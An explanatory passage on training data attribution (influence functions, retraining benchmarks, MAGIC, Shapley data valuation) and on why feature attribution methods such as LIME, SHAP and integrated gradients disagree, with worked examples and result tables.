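The *influence function* estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, where θ stands for the model's parameters, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z. Reducing the weight of z by ε means minimising J(θ) − εL(z, θ), and ε = 1/N removes z completely. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ) = ε∇L(z, θ)

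When ε rises slightly from zero, θ has to move so that the two sides stay equal. To first order, this gives H · dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ), where H is the Hessian of J. Solving for dθ/dε, setting ε = 1/N and applying the chain rule to the query's loss gives

change in query loss ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For example, a model with one parameter, θ, learns the mean of 100 numbers by minimising ½(θ − z)². The mean is 3, and one of the numbers is 13. H = 1 and the gradient for that number is 3 − 13 = −10, so the formula predicts that removing it changes θ by −10/100 = −0.1. The other 99 numbers average 2.899, so the true change is −0.101.

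The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum where H is invertible. In practice, training usually stops before a neural network reaches a minimum, and the loss is flat in many directions. H is also far too large to store, since a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Practical versions therefore replace parts of the formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC, and *TRAK* (2023) introduced the last method in the table.

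| Technique | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Damping | Adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that the matrix has an inverse |
| Gauss–Newton | Replaces H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature |
| LiSSA | Estimates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient by repeated small steps |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Treat each layer's curvature as a product of two much smaller matrices |
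| TrackStar | Compresses the gradients and uses their correlations in place of H |
| GradSim | Leaves H out and compares compressed gradients directly |
| TRAK | Projects gradients onto a few random directions and averages over several models |

Some of these changes alter the target. With λ = 1, the predicted change in the mean halves to −0.05. Sindlinger and colleagues also scale all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones don't dominate. In the example, 2 and 13 would then get scores of equal size, although removing 13 moves the mean about ten times as far as removing 2.

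### Fragile estimates, or the wrong target?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with retraining on networks of increasing size. On a tiny network for classifying irises, where they could compute H exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. For larger image classifiers, they used the query with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. The table gives the rank correlations.

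| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Agreement mostly fell as networks got deeper. Weight decay lowered agreement for two of the networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning.

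But they got their reference values by removing an example and continuing training from the finished parameters, rather than by training a new model. In the experiments in the table, this continued training lasted for 6% of the original steps. They checked this shortcut against retraining from scratch and found similar results. On ImageNet, however, when they continued training for two epochs with *all* the data, one query's loss fell by 0.679, much more than removing one of the 1.2 million images could be expected to change it.

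The same thing happens in the example of the mean if training stops early, at θ = 2.5. Continuing training without the number 13 raises θ to 2.899, a change of +0.399. With all 100 numbers present, the extra training would have raised θ by 0.5, so the removal itself changes θ by −0.101. The influence function gives −0.105, which is close to the effect of the removal but has the opposite sign to the total change.

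Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Warm start: retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the finished parameters.
- Proximity: damping penalises movement away from those parameters.
- Non-convergence: retraining includes the effect of training for longer.
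- Linearisation: the formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Solver error: LiSSA and similar methods only estimate the product with H⁻¹.

They measured each part by how far it moved the network's outputs, on tasks from regression to language modelling. The differences from warm start, proximity and non-convergence were much larger than the linearisation and solver errors. They therefore defined a new target that leaves out the three large differences, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimises

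(average change in predictions on the training data) − (1/N) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ is the trained model's parameters. The average change is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared distance between the old and new predictions. The PBRF thus raises the loss on z while keeping everything else close to the trained model. In the early-stopping example, with λ = 0, it moves θ by −0.106, close to the influence estimate of −0.105.

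For each of five MNIST networks, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and each reference.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished parameters | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
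| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The influence estimates approximated retraining poorly but mostly approximated the PBRF well. More computation reduces the solver error but not the linearisation error, which happened to be small. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later interpreted its estimates as approximations to the PBRF, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) used the PBRF as its reference instead of retraining.

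Comparing an influence estimate with the PBRF tests the estimate's arithmetic but not how well it predicts the effect of retraining, because the PBRF's definition includes the same damping constant as the estimate. In the example of the fully trained mean with λ = 1, both give a change of −0.05, while the true change is −0.101. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled examples, a common use of influence estimates, doesn't require predicting the effect of retraining. That prediction is still necessary for learning what a model would be like without certain data.

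Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead attribute the low correlations to leave-one-out retraining, which they argue is mostly noise because one example changes the distribution of trained models so little. With only 20 removals per entry, even unrelated quantities would often correlate by 0.2 or more in either direction, so the table can't rule this out. They also prove a link between the influence formula and retraining. If training runs long enough with shrinking steps and settles at a local minimum, the derivative of the final parameters with respect to an example's weight converges to the influence formula, plus a term in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. In a small regression task, the derivative and the formula correlated at about 0.9 late in training.

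### Testing predictions on groups of examples

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to measure. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), now the standard test, uses this:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Retrain on each subset and record the query's loss, often averaged over several runs.
3. Predict each loss by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
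4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and results, and average it over queries.

Noise between runs still lowers the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measures the ratio r of the variance between runs on the same subset to the variance between subsets. With k runs per subset, the expected correlation is multiplied by 1/√(1 + r/k). The last two columns apply this formula to a perfect predictor of the average loss.

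| Model and data | Ratio r (median over queries) | Best correlation, 1 run | Best correlation, 5 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.4 from single runs is therefore close to the maximum attainable on CIFAR-10 but mediocre on QNLI. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their correction reproduced standard five-run scores with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings.

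The LDS has other limitations that more runs would not remove. It uses rank correlation, which ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged. It also uses only average outputs, so it misses examples that mainly affect the variation between runs.

Adding up individual scores also loses joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it sees group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group's Shapley value is 1/4. The predicted total for any two groups is therefore 1/2, although groups 1 and 3 are enough for success and groups 1 and 2 aren't. The scores would be the same if each group contributed 1/4 independently.

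A good linear datamodeling score (LDS) also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked examples are the relevant ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about noisy retraining targets and instead tests whether methods find the documents that state invented facts. Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences with a given grammatical construction or fact, then retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the construction or fact from those sentences. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact.

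Retraining a large language model hundreds of times takes too much compute. *LoRIF* (2026) recommends a substitute, the *tail-patch score*, which is the increase in the probability of the query's correct answer after one more training step on the examples a method ranks highest. This score agreed with the LDS for every method tested except RepSim. That agreement could only be checked on models small enough to retrain, so using the tail-patch score on the largest models assumes that it holds for them too.

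### Differentiating through a training run

Training is a sequence of small updates, so the chain rule can give the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each example's weight. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) made this practical for models with billions of parameters. The method saves some intermediate states of a training run and works backwards from the last update to the first. It holds the random choices fixed, so it estimates an example's effect on that particular run.

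With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. The best earlier method scored 0.25 on the classifier, and earlier methods did no better than chance on Gemma. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) compared methods on GPT-2 using 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature in each as constant.

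Some of MAGIC's lead may come from a difference in targets, since even a perfect predictor of the average over runs can't predict how one run will differ from that average. This probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because such a predictor could still reach a correlation of 0.85 with single runs, according to the GPT-2 row in the noise table. The limit would be lower for tests that remove less data.

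MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because it uses the derivative to make a straight-line estimate. Each query also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, a problem that *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses by extending the method to many queries. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples don't change the derivative abruptly. Researchers sometimes have to modify the training procedure to achieve this.

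Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found further limits in *MathaMAGICal*, where they trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As the calculation worked backwards through a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.4% per step compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another. In a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 over windows of 100 steps.

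Those accurate scores didn't carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks of text correlated at 0.09 or less. A developer who deleted the blocks ranked most harmful and retrained with a new seed would have little reason to expect an improvement. The order of the data may partly explain the low correlations. *f-INE* (2025) reports a case where the same example received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came late.

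Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in run after run, and their average score was close to zero. Yet removing all of them for eight epochs left the model unable to solve any of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing random blocks. Individual scores that are accurate for small removals can therefore add up to a badly wrong prediction for a large one. (The worked examples also had the same format as the test, which may account for some of the effect.)

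### Shapley values of training data

Here the players are training examples, or the data sets of different owners, and u(S) is the performance of a model trained on the data in S. Two copies of a training example can be redundant, like the inputs of the OR function, so leave-one-out retraining may give both a score near 0, while Shapley values divide the credit between them. Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset, so researchers rely on estimators that they usually can't check.

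Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, derive a reference value for cases with many owners. Adding one owner's data to the pooled data of k others changes the pool by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k. Averaging over all k gives, for I owners,

Shapley value ≈ (nᵢ / n̄) · cᵢ · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

where nᵢ is the size of the owner's data set, n̄ is the average size, and cᵢ measures how far the owner's data differ from typical data in ways that affect performance. With 1,000 owners, twice the average amount of data and cᵢ = 0.5, the value is about 0.0075. An estimator with an error of 0.01 might sound accurate, but its error would be larger than the value itself.

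The formula's relative error shrinks only as 1/ln I, where I is the number of owners, so halving the error at 50 owners would take 2,500 owners. In a simulation with up to 3,500 owners, three estimators moved closer to the formula as the number of owners grew. The simulation involved no model training, because performance was a smooth function of the average features of the pooled data. The proof assumes similar smoothness, and Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover performance measures that depend on a complex training procedure. For a neural network, the formula is therefore only a proxy, and an estimator could match it closely but still be far from the exact Shapley values.

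## How often methods disagree, and what agreement proves

When nobody can compute the exact value of a measure, an obvious check is to run a second method and see whether the results match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 22 of them almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers weren't comparable between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

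### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Debt | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Savings | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Loan length | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Ranked by absolute value, method A's top three features are income, debt and age, and method B's are debt, income and savings. The first four measures below use these top-three lists, and the last two use all five features.

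| Measure | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that are on both lists | 0.67 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are on both lists with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are on both lists in the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two orderings | 0.80 |
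| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.80 |

One pair of explanations can therefore score anything from 0 to 0.80. The measures also have different chance levels. On average, two random orderings of *d* features have a feature agreement of *k*/*d* and a rank agreement of 1/*d*.

In their main experiments, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four data sets. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input (the gradient times the feature's value), integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. One data set, COMPAS, has seven features describing 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predict whether a commercial tool rated each defendant as high-risk. For a neural network on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank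 correlations for some defendants. Sampling noise can't account for much of this, because KernelSHAP covered all 128 feature subsets, which made its Shapley values exact, and the other sampling methods ran until more samples made little difference.

Feature agreement was somewhat higher, partly because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two such lists always share at least three features, and random orderings would score 0.71 on average. They also found lower rank agreement on a credit data set with 20 features than on COMPAS, but the agreement expected by chance is also lower on the credit data, at 0.05 compared with 0.14.

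On news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance for an article of average length. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels. Sarpong and Commey summarise Krishna and colleagues' results as a median rank correlation below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues report no such overall figure.

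They also asked 25 people, about half of them academics, to choose between conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, participants saw the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most strongly, yet they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When they saw a disagreement, they picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient × input 7% of the time. Their reasons often had nothing to do with the explanations shown, such as a method's theory or how recently it was published (33%), or a habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%). Another 32% of the reasons were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition.

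The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no rule. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. The other two used a measure of faithfulness.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement seems to come from methods measuring different things. In the COMPAS results, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but each pair consistently disagreed with the other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how steeply the output changes, while gradient × input and integrated gradients are meant to divide the output, or its difference from a baseline, among the features.

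*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* reproduces the COMPAS disagreement and reports that, among methods that don't use plain gradients, each feature's attributions can correlate strongly across people even though the methods rank the features differently for one person. A change of baseline can cause this. For example, suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, the features average 0 and 2, and a person has values 1 and 2.5. A baseline of zeros gives attributions of 1 and 2.5, so x₂ ranks first. Using the averages as the baseline gives 1 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first. Across many people, the two attributions for x₂ always differ by 2, so their correlation is 1.

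Interactions between features are another cause. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, compared three measures of a feature's importance across a whole data set:

- Partial dependence importance is the variance of the average prediction as the feature changes.
- SHAP importance is the average squared Shapley value.
- Permutation importance is the average squared change in the prediction when random values replace the feature.

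They prove that the explanations behind these measures are identical if the model has no interactions. One of their examples outputs x₀ when x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise. If all three features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the importances are:

| Measure | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial dependence | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| SHAP | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Permutation | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

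Changing x₁ switches the output between x₀ and x₂ but leaves the average prediction at 0, so partial dependence gives it no importance. SHAP divides each interaction equally between its features, while permutation importance counts it in full for each of them. Laberge and colleagues found the same pattern in a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals, where the working-day feature ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, and had no importance by partial dependence.

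Their remedy is to split the data into regions with weaker interactions and explain the model separately in each. If the example is split at x₁ = 0, all three measures give the active feature an importance of 1/3 and the others 0. The others include x₁, even though it determines which feature the model uses, so readers need to see the split as well as the explanations to learn that x₁ matters.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to disagreements caused by dependence between features. With up to eight regions, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model and the pair of methods. Any split should reduce disagreement somewhat, because each region's attributions are relative to its own average and tend to be smaller. In the earlier study, even random splits reduced disagreement, but splits chosen to weaken interactions reduced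 it more than random splits did, and more than splits chosen to make the attributions as small as possible.

Explanations can also differ because the models being explained differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models that made the same predictions, using 20 data sets. In 76.8% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Both explanations may be correct, since two models can reach the same prediction from different features.

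### The argument from agreement

If disagreement is a warning sign, agreement might seem reassuring. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical indicator of robustness. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) suggests, with some caution, that agreement can serve as a proxy for faithfulness. The argument needs three premises:

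1. The methods have the same target.
2. Each method is right more often than chance.
3. Their errors are independent.

If two methods don't estimate the same quantity, their agreement may be a coincidence. In the OR example, the gradient with respect to x₁ and the effect of removing x₁ are both 0. Someone who took the two zeros as confirmation that x₁ is unimportant would overlook a redundant feature.

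If the features are independent, the explanations behind partial dependence and permutation importance agree on every input only when the model has no interactions. This follows from the formulas that Laberge and colleagues derive. Agreement between the two can therefore show that a model has no interactions, but only if it holds across the whole data set rather than for one prediction.

Methods can also agree perfectly when none of them provides any information about the question. In the earlier example of three one-feature models with different slopes at the input, every method that satisfies completeness gives the feature the same attribution in all three, so agreement among even a hundred such methods would not help a user determine the slope. If two methods are each right only 30% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, they are right only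 16% of the time when they agree.

Chance performance is also a practical concern when explaining a model's internals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a proof that existing causal abstraction methods, which match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, can produce explanations even for random networks.

Suppose two methods answer a two-way question, such as whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and each is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so they agree in 58%. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time (49/58). If their errors are identical, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time, so the second method adds no information.

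| Correlation between errors | How often the methods agree | How often a shared answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

So for methods of a given accuracy, more frequent agreement makes each agreement less informative. The rate of agreement alone doesn't show how reliable a shared answer is. Two methods that agree 79% of the time could be the pair in the third row, whose shared answers are right 75% of the time. Or each could be right 88% of the time, with independent errors, and their shared answers would be right 98% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires testing the methods on some questions with known answers.

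Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. Suppose two methods each correctly identify the most important of 20 features 70% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other 19. If their errors are independent, then when the methods pick the same feature, it is the correct one 99% of the time. Much of this advantage disappears if the methods tend to pick the same wrong feature.

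### Agreement from shared evidence

One reason explanation methods make the same errors is that some are the same calculation under different names. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, gradient × input gives exactly the same attributions as the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit backwards through the network one layer at a time. With the same value function and background data, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP compute the same Shapley values, except for KernelSHAP's sampling error. Their agreement confirms that KernelSHAP used enough samples, but it is no evidence that the value function suits the user's question.

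LIME differs more from the other two, but it also runs the model on altered inputs that may be unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this, in which someone trains a model to discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Both methods can then wrongly indicate that the protected attribute doesn't matter, because both rely on those artificial inputs.

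Psychologists' standard check for this problem is to measure several traits by several methods, as Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Coston (2026) explains in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. *Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same trait agree, and *discriminant validity* means that a measure doesn't capture traits it isn't supposed to. For example, a depression questionnaire should correlate more strongly with a clinician's rating of depression than with an anxiety questionnaire. If it doesn't, the two questionnaires may be measuring how people fill in forms.

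For attributions, the "traits" can be different models. In the chemistry experiments described earlier, KernelSHAP's values for two kinds of support vector machine resembled each other far more than they resembled the model-specific values for the same machine, which is the opposite of what the test requires. The agreement between KernelSHAP's two sets of values was not evidence of accuracy. KernelSHAP could still have been right, since the two machines may have behaved similarly and the value functions differed.

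Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, show that agreement between two measures can be misleading when both use the same evidence. They studied scores for language-model outputs, not attributions. One score measured how much the first 50 characters of two models' answers differed, and was meant to detect cases where only one model refused a request. They report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.985 when the score was compared with a search for refusal keywords in the same 50 characters, but 0.592 when it was compared with judgements of the complete answers.

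The models' stock opening phrases probably explain the gap. When asked about the best way to steal a car, both models refused, but only one began with "I cannot". The score and the keyword search both treated this as a disagreement. Eleven of the 13 pairs of answers that the keyword search flagged were of this kind.

What counts as a refusal is debatable, so Weon and Kang rely more on a question-answering experiment in which they varied only how much of each answer the score and the proxy check used. At 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.184 higher against the proxy check than against actual correctness, and the score separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. From 120 characters onwards, the gap was at most 0.045. Someone relying only on the proxy check would have preferred the 50-character version, where the score and the check agreed most.

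They recommend applying the quick check to text that the score didn't use. For attributions, the equivalent is a measurement that doesn't depend on the method's own calculations. Exact patching is one such measurement, and it showed that the gradient estimates for the robot model π0.5 were wrong.

### Averaging explanations

Some researchers combine conflicting explanations instead of choosing one. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) supports this by showing that the average squared error of several explanations equals the squared error of their average plus their average squared distance from that average. The averaged explanation therefore has a lower squared error than the individual explanations have on average, unless they are all identical. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) derives a similar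 result for weighted averages, where the gain also depends on how much the explanations differ.

The identity and its usefulness both depend on there being a single true explanation. In the OR example, x₁ has a removal effect of 0 and an addition effect of 1. Their average is 1/2, which happens to equal the Shapley value. If the target is the removal effect, the average has a squared error of 0.25. This is lower than the two scores' mean squared error of 0.5, but the removal score alone has no error. With three redundant components instead of two, the average is still 1/2 but the Shapley value is 1/3, so the average matches none of the three targets. Averaging also keeps any error that the methods share.

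Methods also produce attributions on different scales, which makes them hard to average. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) rescales each explanation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging. This stops the method with the largest numbers from dominating, but it moves the zero point. Attributions of 0, 1 and 5 become about −0.9, −0.5 and 1.4, so a feature with no effect appears to count against the prediction. The rescaled values also no longer add up to the change in output.

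Averaging explanations can also hide disagreement between methods. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes three methods that give a feature scores of v, v and −2v. The average is 0, which looks like agreement that the feature is irrelevant. The paper instead averages the feature's ranks and penalises disagreement about its sign. Others have tried to remove the disagreement by training networks so that different methods' explanations correlate. Laberge and colleagues note that this tends to make the networks more linear, so the training changes the model that the explanations describe.

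### Choosing the explanation that suits

Disagreement between methods also lets people choose the answer they want. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as disclosing one counterfactual explanation while withholding others that are better by an agreed criterion. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision. Attributions can be cherry-picked too. A company that wanted to show that its rental forecasts ignored working days could publish the partial dependence result and omit the permutation result, without reporting any false numbers.

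If six methods each have an independent 70% chance of placing a protected attribute among the top three features, the chance that at least one leaves it out is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. A lender that can also choose among several equally accurate models has even more chances to find an explanation that omits the attribute. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* describes a case in which sex is one of the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a tree-based model that makes the same prediction, so a fairness audit could flag one model and pass the other.

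People can select explanations this way without intending to deceive. The participants who preferred explanations that matched their intuition were selecting too, and this habit is especially harmful when the explanation is meant to show whether a model does something unexpected. Selection would be harder if researchers chose the target and the method before seeing any results and published every explanation they computed.

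### A protocol for real disagreements

Sarpong and Commey's protocol compares the outputs and features that two methods explain (step 1), their value functions and baselines (step 2), and their errors against a larger-budget reference (step 3). Any remaining disagreement counts as substantive (step 4). The table applies the protocol to four conflicts.

| Conflicting results | What the protocol finds |
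| --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP on the probability and on the log odds | Different outputs (step 1) |
| The gradient and KernelSHAP | The gradient has no value function or baseline (step 2) |
| Gradient × input, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros | Gradient × input is the one-step version of integrated gradients, so the gap is numerical error (step 3) |
| Fixed-baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients, both exact and with the same baseline | A substantive disagreement (step 4) |

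The earlier example of (x₁ + x₂)³ belongs in the last row. The two methods disagree because they divide the interaction between the features by different rules, not because either is wrong. The first three steps don't compare those rules.

This case is typical of those that reach the fourth step. Two estimates of the same quantity can't differ by more than the sum of their errors, so if both errors appear small, a large gap means that the targets differ or that an error went undetected. Sarpong and Commey's broader principle for comparing methods also requires the same integration path and the same way of perturbing inputs. Adding these requirements to the second step would identify the cause in the last row of the table.

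## Testing a method where the right answer is known

Researchers can measure how often a method is wrong by testing it on cases with known answers. For small systems, they can compute Φ or Shapley values exactly. For larger ones, they set the answer themselves by generating data from a known rule, planting a shortcut in real data, or building a model that contains a chosen mechanism.

The known answer can be either the process that generated the data or the features that influence the model's prediction, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out. Attributions describe the model, so an attribution that doesn't match the process that generated the data isn't necessarily wrong.

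### Data from a known rule

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* used simulated data in which each outcome was the sum of 12 separate feature effects plus random noise. The researchers trained neural networks on this data, with 200 repetitions per setting, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. Shapley-based methods and integrated gradients with an average-value baseline correlated strongly with the true effects. For continuous features, the plain gradient's correlations varied widely around zero. A linear effect shows why, because βx changes from case to case while its gradient is always β.

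A second simulation used 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome, and the methods had to identify those 10. The gradient was almost perfect when the effects were linear, while integrated gradients did noticeably worse than in the first simulation. The same method can therefore succeed or fail on similar data, depending on what it has to identify.

The rule that generated the data in these simulations is known, but the networks are only assumed to have learned it. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) raises this objection to all tests of this kind. The weakest effects had a coefficient of 0.1 against noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a low correlation could result from errors in the network or in the method. The data also had no correlated features or interactions, two of the main reasons attribution methods disagree.

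*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) removes the assumption by setting a network's weights by hand. Another option is to train the network normally and then check what it learned.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted special words into film reviews and online comments and changed the labels to match. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, the order of two words determined it. In a third, a word determined the label only if a second special word was also present.

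One classifier was trained on a mixture of altered and original texts, and another on the original texts alone. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the first classifier was right at least 99.7% of the time, and the second was right 50% of the time. The first classifier must therefore have used the planted words.

The table gives results for short film reviews. Precision is the share of a method's top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, using the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the word-order shortcut. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and BERT is a transformer. Both represent each word as a vector, so the gradient for a word has many entries, and the researcher has to reduce them to one number.

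| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, word order | BERT, single word | BERT, word order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, vector length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

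Gradient × input found the single-word shortcut every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. The length of the gradient was the best measure for BERT, but it found only about half of the two-word shortcut in the LSTM. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the same reversal appeared on the other two data sets.

A precision of about 0.5 could also mean that the LSTM used only one of the two words. The accuracy check can't rule this out for the shortcut that requires a second word, because that word appeared in every test text, so a classifier that ignored it would still have been right. Bastings and colleagues put single special words into ordinary training texts to discourage the LSTM from relying on just one. Other methods usually found both words in the same LSTM, so the gradient probably did miss one.

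Image classifiers need similar checks. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) warns that a classifier may ignore a planted feature that predicts the label perfectly if the original image is already informative enough. It therefore reassigns labels so that the original content predicts them less well. If a watermark at the top of an image indicates one class and a watermark at the bottom indicates the other, pixels at both edges have to count as correct, because a classifier can look only at the top and treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other class.

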